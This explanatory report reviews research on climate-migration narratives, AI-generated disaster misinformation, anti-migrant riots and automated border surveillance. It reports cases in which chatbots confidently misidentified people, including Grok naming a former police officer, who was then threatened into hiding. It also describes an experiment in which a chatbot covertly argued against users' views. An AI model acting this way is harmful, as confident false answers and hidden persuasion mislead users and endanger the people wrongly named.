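Charities and activists have often warned of millions of climate refugees to give climate change a human face and persuade governments to cut emissions. In *Contesting crisis narratives amidst climatic breakdown*, Sim-Sarka (2025) argues that governments have instead responded by preparing to keep the migrants out. Sim-Sarka writes that institutions in rich countries treat climate migration as a coming crisis and favour research that predicts where migrants will come from, partly to help secure borders. The article is a critical essay and does not measure whether such warnings make the public more hostile towards migrants.

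In experiments that Adema reviews, members of a majority group read projections that their share of the population would shrink, which caused negative feelings towards minorities and increased support for restricting immigration. These projections were not about climate, but a prediction of 200 million climate refugees could have a similar effect.

Alarming numbers are also hard to avoid. Martin Rodriguez wants to replace misinformed accounts of migration, but he opens his paper with an estimate that more than 200 million people could be displaced by 2050. He makes clear that most would stay within their own countries, but he doesn't mention in the opening that the estimate is the World Bank's worst case.

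### Arrivals that people expect or imagine

A Dutch law offers unusually direct evidence that people can react to migrants who have not arrived. In October 2023 the lower house of parliament passed the Dispersal Act, which would require all 342 municipalities to house asylum seekers, up from the 119 that did so at the time. A general election was held six weeks later, before the law could bring asylum seekers to any new municipality.

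Adema compared municipalities that already housed asylum seekers with those that now expected to. Both groups had followed similar trends until 2021. By 2025, the far-right vote had risen 0.6 percentage points more in the places expecting to become hosts, and most of this difference had appeared by the 2023 election. Each additional percentage point of expected asylum seekers there raised the far-right vote by about 1.2 points, three times the conventional average effect of actual arrivals. The effect explains only a small part of the far right's national rise from 19% to 27% in 2023. Some voters may have wanted to stop the law without becoming more hostile to migrants.

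The expectation in this case was accurate, at least as the law stood, but many beliefs about migration are not. In a recent British survey, many people thought net migration was rising when it was falling. VoxDev's *How do labour market fears shape attitudes toward refugees?* (2025) reports that in Uganda and Ethiopia, prejudice grew when residents saw refugees as competitors for their jobs, but actual competition did not necessarily increase it.

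Adema's review finds that correcting such beliefs with accurate information about the number and background of migrants does little to change people's attitudes or the policies they prefer. Information about benefits may work better. Maystadt's (2026) summary of recent research reports that inclusive refugee policies reduce prejudice when residents are well informed.

If beliefs can change votes without any arrivals, a false story could too. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, politicians claimed that Haitian migrants in Ohio were eating people's cats and dogs. City officials repeatedly said there was no evidence for this, but the claim helped spread fear of migrants.

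## False AI-generated content after disasters and attacks

After an attack, a false name for the attacker can lead a crowd to target a mosque, and after a flood, a rumour about relief workers can keep victims from asking for help. Both have happened without AI. AI would make such harm more common only if falsehoods had been too expensive, too slow to produce or too unconvincing to cause it more often.

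Many people who make false AI-generated content don't care what viewers believe, so not all of it is disinformation. A joke video of sharks in a hotel pool becomes false content once someone reposts it as news.

### From an event to a crowd

After an attack or a flood, people urgently want to know who did it or whether a relative is alive, but reliable news comes slowly. *After the Flood Came the Lies* (Long, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Helene struck Rutherford County, North Carolina, in September 2024, emergency operators received more than 500 requests about missing people within hours, while phone masts and power lines were down. While waiting for news, people can now ask a chatbot, which may answer confidently even when it lacks reliable information.

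AI's biggest effect is on how false content is produced. In September 2026, fake storm warnings for individual American states spread on Facebook. Lead Stories' *Storm Of Made-Up Severe Weather Posts Floods Timelines* (2026) shows that they followed one template, with an AI-generated radar map and a list of dangers. Only the names of the state and its cities changed. The warnings gave no date, so they never went out of date. One map showed what looked like a hurricane over Indiana. AI can also imitate local speech, which once required a local speaker. Realism has improved less evenly. In one popular AI clip of the 2026 Nepal floods, a man briefly splits into two and collapsing houses turn into boulders.

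How far a post spreads still depends mostly on the platforms, whose software favoured emotional material long before AI could generate video from text. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied 100 viral posts on each of three platforms during recent disasters. It concluded that algorithms amplified conspiracy theorists and sidelined life-saving information, as Chopra (2025) reports in *Extreme weather misinformation 'putting lives at risk,' study warns*. But the study cannot show how much the algorithms helped, because it left out posts that did not spread. Platforms are also slow to remove posts. In Nepal, they took 24 to 48 hours to act on posts that officials had reported, according to The Kathmandu Post (2026).

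Many people who watch an AI-generated video of a shark swimming past a hotel bar are amused rather than deceived, so view counts don't measure how many people believe a video. AI can also make people doubt things that are true. After a flash flood in Nepal killed more than a thousand people, Full Fact had to confirm that it had really happened, in *No, the Nepal flash flood was not a hoax*. Software for detecting AI images doesn't settle such doubts, because it often labels authentic pictures as fake, according to *Weekly Pulse 21 May* (2026), a bulletin from the European Digital Media Observatory.

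Few people who believe a false video act on it, and what they do is usually harmless. Khabarhub reported that in 2023 a man in Nepal cancelled his family's bus tickets and bought flights at three times the price after seeing a video that supposedly showed a landslide on their route. He then learned that the video showed a different place. Joining a riot is a much bigger step, because each person has to know where to go and expect others to be there. Organisers can use AI to design a poster, but they still need people who are willing to come.

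### The income from attention

People make many of these videos for money. EDMO's *AI-GENERATED DISINFORMATION HITS A NEW RECORD IN OCTOBER AS INFORMATION INTEGRITY CRUMBLES* (2025) reports that people often make AI content to attract engagement they can turn into income. The same kind of account may post videos of both a dog rescuing a baby and a hurricane. The Kathmandu Post's *In disaster aftermath, Nepal battles a flood of misinformation* (2026) describes the Nepal disaster as "lucrative content" for people chasing views. Some people asked for donations directly. In SBS's *Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026), a security expert said the scammers were mostly individuals looking for easy money, not organised groups.

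AI can make it profitable to post thousands of false clips by lowering the cost of making each one. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one clip in a hundred goes viral and earns $100 and the rest earn nothing, so the average clip earns $1. A clip that takes an editor two hours to make loses money, but one that costs ten cents to generate makes an average profit of ninety cents.

Copying an old flood video is also easy, which helps explain why old footage remains so common. But AI can show events that nobody has filmed or that have not happened yet. During Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, many of the shark videos appeared before the storm hit Jamaica or just as it did, long before anyone could have filmed the aftermath, according to EBU's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa*.

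### Hurricane Melissa and the Nepal floods

Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica four weeks after OpenAI's video generator Sora went live, making it an early test of what happens when almost anyone can make a realistic video. The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* reported that the news agency AFP had found dozens of fakes, most with a visible Sora watermark. Fake videos of the storm got millions of views across X, TikTok and Instagram, according to PBS (2025). The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates* reported that TikTok had removed at least two dozen.

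The fake shark content was probably less dangerous than the AI-generated videos that seemed to show Jamaicans partying, swimming and jet-skiing as Hurricane Melissa approached. Someone who believed those videos might have decided not to take shelter, though it is unknown whether anyone did. AI was only part of the problem. AAP's *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online* found real footage of earlier storms circulating alongside the generated clips, and fake shark images have circulated during hurricanes for at least a decade.

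That October, 210 of the 1,722 articles published by fact-checkers in EDMO's network (12%) dealt with AI-generated content, a record share. AI images of Melissa were among the four false stories that spread most widely in the European Union. The 12% figure reflects what fact-checkers chose to examine, which may differ from what people saw.

On 26 August 2026 a glacier and part of a mountain collapsed on Nepal's border with China and sent water, mud and rock down the valleys. By 12 September the death toll had passed 1,400 and more than 5,650 people were missing, according to *How China and Nepal are battling flood rumours online* (2026), an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express. False videos appeared within hours. Atkinson's *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* and Borkotoky's *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (2026) traced several of them,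 as did AFP. Deccan Chronicle's *Nepal Police Warns Against false, Baseless Claims Over Flood Relief* (2026) reported a rumour that did not rely on video.

| Claim | Kind of falsehood | What fact-checkers or officials said |
|---|---|---|
| A jet bombed a dam and caused the flood | AI-generated | The clip had been online since at least 10 May |
| A wave swept through a Nepali village street | AI-generated | Google's software found an invisible AI watermark |
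| A video showed the glacier collapsing | Real footage from elsewhere | It came from Alaska's Columbia Glacier, days before the flood |
| An elephant rescued a man from the water | Disputed | Atkinson treats it as footage of a flood in India, but Borkotoky reports that it is AI-generated |
| The army and police kept relief goods or let them spoil | Plain rumour | The police denied it |

Two professional fact-checkers classified the same elephant clip differently, so no statistic on the share of AI fakes can be very precise. The dam video also fits two categories because it was AI-generated but was also old material that people reused. Still, Borkotoky writes that the fabrications were not "even mostly" machine-made. Paula Dootson of the Queensland University of Technology similarly told SBS that mislabelled content is the most common visual problem for disaster agencies. Platforms may add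 to this problem by labelling AI videos but not footage from past events.

Some of the people hit hardest saw none of these videos. Online Khabar's *इन्टरनेटविहीन त्रिशूलीपारि* (2026) reported from the far bank of the Trishuli river, where there was no internet and few visiting politicians had reached. According to its headline, the rumours there were more frightening than the deepfakes on social media.

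The link to migration would be strongest if such videos blamed migrants for the disaster. The Nepal fakes blamed saboteurs, and the rumour blamed soldiers and police. One caption on the dam video told viewers to believe in a bombing "before they say it's climate change". VERA Files' *Water dam collapse did NOT cause Nepal-Tibet flood; clip is AI-GENERATED* (2026) found that a Facebook account in the Philippines had posted a version showing a missile. The closest example of blame on migrants followed Helene, when Donald Trump claimed in speeches that the government had spent disaster money on housing them. The agency in charge of the money denied the claim, which did not depend on AI.

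### Where relief work slowed

The best-documented delay also followed Helene, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs disaster relief for the American government, briefly paused work in North Carolina because of threats to its staff. Police arrested a man who later said that social media reports had motivated him, according to PolitiFact. Rumours had spread that FEMA was supposed to help white people last. None of these rumours required an AI-generated image, but PolitiFact reported that such claims deterred storm victims from applying for aid, which may have done more harm than the pause.

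Bittle (2026) reports in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* that emergency managers across the United States could not keep up with rumours in October 2026. He says the confusion slows relief and puts lives at risk. He lists AI as one of several causes, along with staff cuts at government agencies, politicians who distort disasters, and social media companies that have given up checking facts. He opens with the 2023 Maui wildfires, after which thousands of people shared the claim that the government had started the fires with a laser. Another rumour held that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. Given the island's history of colonisation, some families might understandably have believed it.

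Reports from Nepal are less specific. Telangana Today's *Nepal battles misinformation as AI-generated visuals flood social media after disaster* (2026) described fake images as complicating the rescue and the search for missing people. That is plausible, but a report naming an operation that started late would be stronger evidence. It is clearer that false content took up officials' time. During the rescue, two ministries and the telecommunications authority formed a joint team to monitor harmful posts, while the police looked for the people behind them.

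Efforts to remove falsehoods can also remove the truth. Both China and Nepal targeted posts that included some genuine footage, according to AFP, and China punished people for suggesting that the death toll was higher than the official figure. Meanwhile, survivors needed the same platforms that carried the fakes. Shrestha (2026), in *The digital deluge*, calls social media an essential tool in Nepal's mountains, where families use it to find relatives and volunteers use it to organise relief. AI might even help officials write faster warnings, if people trust them, as Bittle (2026) discusses in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*

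### AI and anti-migrant riots

Four outbreaks of anti-migrant violence between 2024 and 2026 show how AI content relates to unrest. They can show how false content affects hostility towards migrants, but not whether climate stress increases that effect, because none of them followed a drought or a flood.

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport, in north-west England. He was a British citizen, born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents. Before the police could name him, social media users spread a false name and claimed he was an asylum seeker who had come by boat. A website called Channel3Now, which collected crime stories to make money, repeated the name. The next evening a crowd attacked Southport's mosque, and riots spread to other towns over the following week.

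AI content did appear before the violence. The Guardian reported in August 2024 that less than three hours after the stabbings, an account called Europe Invasion had posted an AI image of bearded men outside Parliament, one with a knife, behind a crying child. About 900,000 people viewed it. But the image contained no information about the attacker, whereas the false name seemed to identify who was to blame. The title of the London School of Economics' short film *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025) is therefore misleading. One early image is far too little evidence that AI started the riots, and a false name in plain text is a much more likely cause.

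In July 2025, attackers beat a 68-year-old man in Torre Pacheco, a farming town in south-eastern Spain with many Moroccan residents. Far-right groups on Telegram called for a "hunt" for migrants, and several nights of violence followed. The best-known falsehood, which spread before the violence, was a real video of a different assault, miscaptioned as the beating. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that mob violence depends on AI-generated content.

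The British cases of June 2026 involved much more AI. O'Connor, Manzi and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) studied them in *From posts to protests* for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that tracks extremism. In Southampton, disorder followed the sentencing of the man who had murdered Henry Nowak the previous December. Police bodycam footage showed officers handcuffing Nowak as he lay dying. Someone altered a frame so that an officer's hand looked like a claw, and politicians and influencers shared it widely, alongside threats and calls for protests. The chatbot Grok also wrongly identified a former officer as one of those involved. She had left the force more than a year before the murder and told the BBC that threats had forced her into hiding.

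O'Connor and colleagues don't say when the altered picture or Grok's answer first appeared, so it is unclear whether this AI content came before the disorder in Southampton. Anger over the police's conduct was already intense on 21 May, when more than 20,000 posts alleged that officers favour minorities over white people, a claim known as "two-tier policing". The daily number of these posts peaked at nearly 36,000 on 4 June, after police had arrested rioters, so the online anger was partly a response to the riot and the arrests.

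In Belfast the order of events is clearer. A man stabbed Stephen Ogilvie on 8 June, and real footage of the attack soon spread. Within hours of the footage's release, a far-right group published screenshots in which Google's chatbot Gemini appeared to identify what the attacker was shouting, although the audio was very poor. Activists used the answer to justify action against the city's Muslims. AI-made posters advertised protests that later turned into riots. AI therefore helped people interpret the attack and organise a response before the riots began. But the attack was real, and a single post by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson was viewed seven million times. These facts don't show whether the riots would have been smaller without the posters.

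O'Connor and colleagues call generative AI a "core tool" for mobilising people against migrants. They show that activists used it, but not how much it increased mobilisation. They also give two different counts of posts about two-tier policing in the first two weeks of June: more than 200,000 in one place and 87,429 in another. The second is identical to their count of posts calling for "remigration", or mass deportation, so it is probably a copying error.

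### The study of 622 posts

A London School of Economics study is the main attempt to measure the effects of such images. According to The Independent's *Fake AI images stoking anti-immigration protests outside hotels*, it examined 622 posts by groups that promote the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that Muslim migrants are deliberately displacing white Christians. Posts with pictures depicting racist conspiracy theories were amplified about 30% more than others. The newspaper reports that the images were leading more people to join anti-migrant protests.

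The 30% figure does not support that last claim, because it measures how far posts travelled, and people who share a picture may take no action offline. It also compares posts that depict conspiracy theories with posts that don't, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of a striking picture; a striking hand-drawn picture might have spread as far. The accounts may also have saved their best pictures for the days when public anger was highest. The study covers only groups that promote the theory, so the result is weak evidence of what ordinary users see. The newspaper adds that the networks behind the false claims about Southport have relied heavily on AI images since then, so their heaviest use of AI came after the riots.

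### How to show that posts cause attacks

Better evidence on social media and violence comes from Germany, before generative AI. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees between 2015 and early 2017. Attacks and hostile posts might rise together simply because both follow the news. They therefore asked whether attacks rose more in towns where people used Facebook more. In simplified form, their equation is:

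attacks(i, t) = β × use(i) × posts(t) + μ(i) + θ(t) + ε(i, t)

Here i is a municipality and t is a week. Use(i) is the local level of Facebook activity, and posts(t) is the number of posts about refugees that week on the page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. The other terms work as in the equation for climate and conflict, but θ now removes the effect of any national news that week. Müller and Schwarz found a positive β, which means that when hostile posts increased, violence increased more in towns with heavy Facebook use.

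Towns with many Facebook users may also differ in other ways. Their residents might be younger, for instance, and react more strongly to the same news. Müller and Schwarz partly dealt with this by measuring general Facebook use through followers of the German page for Nutella, a chocolate spread with no obvious political associations. Their best evidence comes from internet and Facebook outages, during which the extra violence in heavy-use towns largely disappeared. An outage doesn't change anyone's age or opinion of refugees, so the posts themselves probably contributed to the attacks.

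A similar study of AI would need an event that removed AI content but left the rest of social media running. A long outage of a popular image generator might do this, if researchers could compare places that had relied on it with places that had not. The German result makes it plausible that false AI-generated content could contribute to violence, because such content spreads through the same channels. However, the result cannot show that AI content does more harm than the human posts that appear alongside it. Many of those posts were opinions rather than false claims.

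### What persuasion experiments imply for riots

AI might also do harm by changing people's minds in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or in competition. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Most persuasion studies record only what people say they think, but the donations show that people gave up money as well.

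*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a second experiment, with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

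These results are compatible. AI can be very persuasive when someone gives it their full attention, but much less so when it slips arguments into conversations about other things. This may be because covert persuasion leaves less room for factual claims. In earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with almost 77,000 participants, chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying many such claims, and the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate.

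Neither experiment measured violence, and they imply less about riots than one might expect. The crowd in Southport gathered within about a day, which is too fast for weeks of gradual persuasion. A riot also doesn't require average opinion to change. In a town of 100,000 adults, 300 rioters would be 0.3% of them, and many would already have been hostile to migrants. Such people need a target and a meeting place more than an argument, so the posters in Belfast are a better example of the danger than a debating chatbot.

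A small average effect is only partly reassuring, because an experiment with 3,160 people could still miss a strong effect on one person in a thousand, and rioters may be such people. But it would be wrong to apply the 21 points to hatred of migrants, since people may hold those views much more firmly than their views on an economic policy.

### The case that these fears are overblown

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known sceptical argument, that fears about AI and misinformation were exaggerated because the supply of falsehoods had never been the main limit on their influence. Anyone who wants stories about criminal migrants can already find more than they have time to read, so another thousand would mostly compete with the old ones for the same readers. Higher-quality fakes don't help much either, since a wrong caption on a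 real photograph already convinces people who want to believe it. Personalised messages still have to reach the people they are written for, and political persuasion usually has small effects.

Other researchers add that most people see little false content. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) followed American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election and found that 1% of them accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sites. Budak and colleagues reviewed such evidence in *Nature* in 2024 and concluded that exposure is low for the average user and concentrated among a fringe who look for it. On this view, exposure to false content is more a result of extreme opinions than a cause of them.

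Much of the newer evidence supports them. A rumour stopped relief work in North Carolina, and an old video misled people in Torre Pacheco. The Kathmandu Post (2025) reported that when protests toppled Nepal's government in September 2025, people spread rumours of an army takeover and shared a two-month-old festival video as footage of protesters attacking a temple. The same stories also recur, which suggests that audiences want familiar material. In June 2026 a coalition of campaigners called the coming summer's lies about wildfires "predictable", and Climate Action Against Disinformation's *A Summer of Extreme Lies* describes how these lies returned.

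False claims about attackers are far more common than riots. After a man drove into a crowd in Leipzig in May 2026, far-right groups falsely called him an Afghan or Syrian refugee, according to EDMO. Later that month, after a similar attack in Modena, Italy, several mainstream media outlets published a photograph of the wrong man. EDMO describes a wave of online hatred but no riot in either city. Anyone who studies only Southport and Belfast, where riots followed, will overestimate the danger of a false post. Research on drought and war has the same sampling problem.

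Three parts of the sceptical case look weaker than they did in 2023. The first is the claim that a larger supply of false content hardly matters. During Hurricane Melissa, fake videos from one new tool filled ordinary feeds within a month of the tool's launch and reached millions of people who were probably just following the weather. Low demand for conspiracy theories did not protect these people, because the videos were entertainment. Most may have been harmless, but they competed with safety information when people needed it.

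Second, a concentrated audience is much less reassuring about riots than about elections. A falsehood that reaches only 1% of voters will rarely decide an election, but it could still be dangerous if that 1% includes the people most willing to attack a hostel. Müller and Schwarz found an effect on attacks, which very few people commit, so their results fit this concern.

The sceptics were mainly discussing AI as a tool for making propaganda, but people in Southampton and Belfast also used chatbots as a source of information, and the answers seemed to independently confirm what they already suspected. Unlike a mislabelled video, a chatbot can answer questions about who the officer was or what the attacker shouted. Demand still came first, because someone had to ask. But a confident wrong answer can turn general anger against a particular person, and the former officer in Hampshire went into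 hiding because of one.

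## Automated border surveillance and its effects on movement

Border technology can affect whether migrants arrive at all and how dangerous their journey is, whereas false content mostly harms those who have already arrived. Governments combine automated surveillance with walls, patrols and visa rules that are much older than AI, so it is hard to tell how much of any effect comes from the AI.

### Detecting, identifying, predicting and scoring

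Detection systems scan the ground with cameras and radar mounted on towers, and software alerts a patrol when it detects a person rather than an animal such as a cow. Drones and satellites scan deserts and seas in a similar way. Identification systems compare a face or fingerprint with a database. Other software predicts which routes people will take or how many will come, and humanitarian agencies use similar forecasts to prepare aid. Scoring systems rate visa or asylum applicants, for example by how likely an application is to be fraudulent.

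Mistakes have very different consequences in each case.

| Task | A false alarm | A miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting people | A patrol drives out to meet a cow | A group crosses unseen, or someone who has collapsed gets no help |
| Identifying them | Officers detain the wrong person | A wanted person passes |
| Predicting routes and numbers | Guards and beds go to a place nobody reaches | Arrivals overwhelm a post that expected none |
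| Scoring applicants | An honest applicant comes under suspicion | A fraudulent application succeeds |

### American towers and European databases

Hundreds of autonomous towers now stand along the US border, according to The Marshall Project (2026). The Department of Homeland Security does not class them as "rights-impacting" AI because they only detect people. Civil liberties groups object that the towers can take high-resolution pictures that officials could analyse later. Immigration officers already use a facial recognition tool, Mobile Fortify, far from the border.

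The towers are part of a larger plan to automate border surveillance. The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024) found that one of the twelve components in the border agency's surveillance hub was autonomous, and that the agency wanted nine to be autonomous. Software would then make most surveillance decisions from the moment someone crossed until a patrol stopped them.

DHS's inventory of its AI listed 75 uses at the border agency and 29 at the agency that decides immigration applications (DHS, 2025). Immigration Impact counted 105 active uses across the immigration agencies in the 2024 inventory, up from 39 a year earlier. New rules had required fuller disclosure, so the real growth was probably smaller. For 2025 the department rated 35 law-enforcement uses "high impact", meaning that the AI's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety,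 according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

Information about accuracy is much harder to find. Contractors supplied most of the tools, and only 16% of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inventory entries for those tools included any performance figures, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. The US Government Accountability Office found that DHS law enforcement agencies did not have to consult the department's civil rights office about bias in surveillance technology, so the extent of checks for bias varied.

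Software that screens asylum applications for fraud can be accurate overall and still flag mostly honest applicants. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and that the software catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would be 95% accurate overall, but it would flag 95 fraudulent applications and 495 honest ones, so more than four-fifths of the flagged applications would be honest.

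The European Union's most recent large system is the Entry/Exit System, which went live in October 2025. It records the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU so officials can see who has overstayed. The older Schengen Information System lets border guards and police share alerts about people, including migrants whom a member state has ordered to leave. The European Union's *Annex X Union legislative acts on large-scale it systems* (2024) lists this older system. These databases mainly affect people who pass through official checkpoints, whereas the father and son in the invented millet family, who walked through the hills at night, would be more likely to encounter a surveillance tower.

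### Routes and deaths in Arizona

Enforcement can deter people from crossing or divert them to another part of the border. *Strategic choices of migrants and smugglers in the Central Mediterranean sea* reviews research on the US-Mexican border that found enforcement had little effect on the total number of crossings. People instead moved to longer and more dangerous routes, and a larger share of deaths came from causes such as dehydration.

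In the mid-1990s, most people who crossed from Mexico without permission did so near El Paso and San Diego. The US Border Patrol then adopted a policy of deterrence, and crossings shifted to the Arizona desert, where more migrants died. Jones reports in *Prevention-by-Deterrence Policies Have Counterintuitive Relationship to Migrant Death Crisis* that deaths there stayed high even after fewer people were trying to cross.

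Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border*, tested whether surveillance equipment had pushed people further into difficult terrain in one busy corridor between Sonora and Arizona. They used a method from archaeology and military science to estimate how much energy a person would need to walk across each part of the landscape. They then compared the results with changes in border infrastructure and with the places where searchers had found human remains. The locations of surveillance technology, migrants' routes and the remains were significantly correlated. They argue that surveillance makes the journey as physically demanding as possible, long after migrants have abandoned the old urban crossings.

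The correlation has other possible explanations. The government may put towers where people already cross, and people find remains only where they search. Comparing the routes with changes in the infrastructure makes diversion more plausible but does not rule out these explanations.

A later study of 2,746 deaths in Arizona between 1990 and 2022 helps to explain how longer routes cause deaths. Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2023) compared the heat that the people's bodies produced and absorbed with the heat they could lose. Exertion explained the deaths better than air temperature did. Hotter summers alone therefore do not account for the deaths, although a hard walk is more dangerous on a hot day.

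The towers in the 2021 study predate today's AI, and border agents had to watch the camera feeds. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* (2024) found a substantial increase in deaths in southern Arizona after the Secure Fence Act of 2006, but it examined walls rather than towers. Neither study separates the effect of autonomous towers from that of staffed ones. Towers that need no operator are easier to install in large numbers, so they could divert people even further. If they covered the border without gaps, more people might give up, or patrols might reach them more often before they collapse.

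### Smugglers and settlement

Smugglers can charge more when a route is harder, because migrants have more need of a guide. Most undocumented migrants from Mexico already pay a smuggler. *Weather deviations linked to undocumented migration and return* (Zhu, Chau and colleagues, 2024) analyses survey data in which 93% of undocumented migrants had hired a smuggler for their first crossing, though three-quarters of the records lacked this information. People who have paid a smuggler tend to stay longer in the United States. They may have a debt to repay, and a visit home would mean paying for another crossing.

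*Why Border Enforcement Backfired* (Massey, Durand and Pren, 2016) is the best-known evidence on settlement. For decades, Mexican men had travelled to work mainly in three American states and then gone home. Between 1986 and 2010, the United States spent $35 billion on border enforcement, and the net growth rate of the undocumented population doubled. The researchers concluded that enforcement had discouraged migrants from leaving without deterring them from coming. A circular flow of workers became a settled population of families in all fifty states. Because governments may tighten a border in response to migration, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences enforcement but should not otherwise influence migration.

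Stricter border enforcement can increase a country's migrant population if it reduces returns more than arrivals. Suppose 100 workers arrive each year and 80 go home, so the migrant population grows by 20. If stricter enforcement reduces arrivals to 90 and returns to 50, the population grows by 40 a year instead. De Haas and colleagues report that border controls did reduce returns more than arrivals in the short to medium term.

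Later figures partly support this account. The number of undocumented Mexicans in the United States fell from 6.9 million in 2005 to 4.9 million in 2017, while border enforcement continued. But the number who had been in the country for at least ten years rose from about 2.8 million (41%) to 4.1 million (83%), which suggests that many earlier arrivals had settled for good.

This research also predates AI, and it concerns workers who would otherwise have gone home. It applies much less to families fleeing a war, who would probably have stayed anyway. But if automated surveillance makes each crossing more expensive, seasonal workers would have the same reason to settle as before.

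Zhu and colleagues link weather in migrants' home communities to both departures and returns. They followed 48,313 people in 84 Mexican farming communities from 1992 to 2018 and compared communities within the same state. After a very dry maize season, a person's chance of making a first undocumented crossing the next year rose by 0.3 percentage points, an increase of roughly a third over the average annual rate of about 0.9%. Undocumented migrants were also less likely to return if extreme rainfall continued in their home communities. Drought can therefore encourage people to leave, while bad weather at home and the expense of crossing the border can discourage them from returning.

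The drought result is modest evidence. The researchers tested eight kinds of weather, and only one had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis, which could easily happen by chance. The result is more convincing because dryness outside the growing season had no such effect. The increase appeared only in households that owned land, a business or property, as one would expect if poor families could not pay a smuggler. But the estimate for households without assets is too imprecise to show that they responded differently.

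### People who never leave

Border policy can also keep people in dangerous places. Researchers have measured this immobility less often than immobility caused by poverty, because nobody counts the people who decide against a journey. Benveniste, Oppenheimer and Fleurbaey (2020) used a model to estimate it in *Effect of border policy on exposure and vulnerability to climate change*.

They began with a standard model of the world economy and climate that divides the world into 16 regions, and added migration between them. In simplified form:

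moves(o, d, t) = G(o, d, t) × π(o, d)

Here o is the region people leave, d is their destination and t is the year. G is the estimated number of people who would move, given each region's population and income, the distance between them, whether they share a language, and how much money migrants send home. The term π represents border policy and equals 1 if borders stay as they are, 0 if they close completely and 2 if they open enough to double migration. In a fourth scenario, π is 0 only between richer and poorer parts of the world.

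Exposure here means the cost of climate damage as a share of a region's GDP. Most migrants, especially those from poorer regions, moved to places where this share was lower. They moved for higher incomes rather than safety, but richer regions also suffer less from climate change. In the model's most unequal comparison, exposure differed by as much as ten percentage points of GDP. Closing borders therefore kept people in regions that would suffer more.

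Closed borders also reduced the money that migrants sent home, which families could have used to cope with a bad harvest. Income per person fell by about 2% in the worst-affected regions. Opening borders raised income per person by as much as 2.6% in Central America. Neither policy noticeably affected global temperature.

In the model, climate change increased international migration in 2100 by only 0.3% to 1.1%. With medium warming and current borders, that was about 75,000 extra people. Most of the people whom closed borders trapped in dangerous regions would therefore have left for economic reasons, not because of climate change.

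Benveniste and colleagues acknowledge that they used regional averages. A migrant might leave a fairly safe village for a slum on a flood plain and be worse off, even if the destination region was safer on average. Young, healthy people are also more likely to migrate, which can leave a more vulnerable population behind. The model also assumes that climate affects migration only through income, so the model omits people who flee a storm or a rising sea.

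The scenario of completely closed borders probably overstates how many people would be trapped, because some people still get across real borders. The researchers list four ways people respond to restrictions: they take another route or choose another country, use a different legal or illegal channel, leave before the rules tighten, or stop going home. Automated surveillance could make the first two responses harder, which would bring reality closer to the closed-border scenario.

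In 2020 the United States used a public health order, Title 42, to turn migrants back during the pandemic, and many were stuck in Mexico. That summer, floods hit a camp of asylum seekers at Matamoros. *Prioritizing involuntary immobility in climate policy and disaster planning* (Thalheimer, Cottier and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of how entry rules expose people to natural hazards. It also warns that refugees confined to camps by host countries cannot escape the heat. By 2050, under a moderate projection, each of the fifteen hottest camps could have nearly 200 or more days of dangerous heat a year.

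Law rather than technology stopped these people from moving. *‘Every day it’s more barriers’* (Milman, 2026) reports that American law, like the Refugee Convention, does not recognise climate displacement as grounds for asylum. Removing every surveillance tower would not give a farmer from a dry district the right to enter. AI matters because it helps governments enforce such rules at a lower cost.

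### Does surveillance cause unrest or suppress it?

The best test of Kasirzadeh's loop, in which surveillance and resistance increase each other, looked at police in China rather than border guards. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition, and found that police bought more of the technology in the three months after unrest. This supports half of the loop, since resistance seems to increase surveillance.

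The other half does not. Police buy more AI in places where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause unrest. To avoid this, the economists looked at weather that makes protests more likely, such as a clear day when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. They asked whether such weather produced less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition:

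unrest(i, t) = β₁ × AI(i, t−1) + β₂ × weather(i, t) + β₃ × weather(i, t) × AI(i, t−1) + other terms

Here i is a prefecture, an area below the level of a province, and t is a three-month period. AI(i, t−1) is the amount of AI that police had accumulated by the previous period. The other terms control for permanent differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes. The key number, β₃, measures how much police AI changes the effect of the weather.

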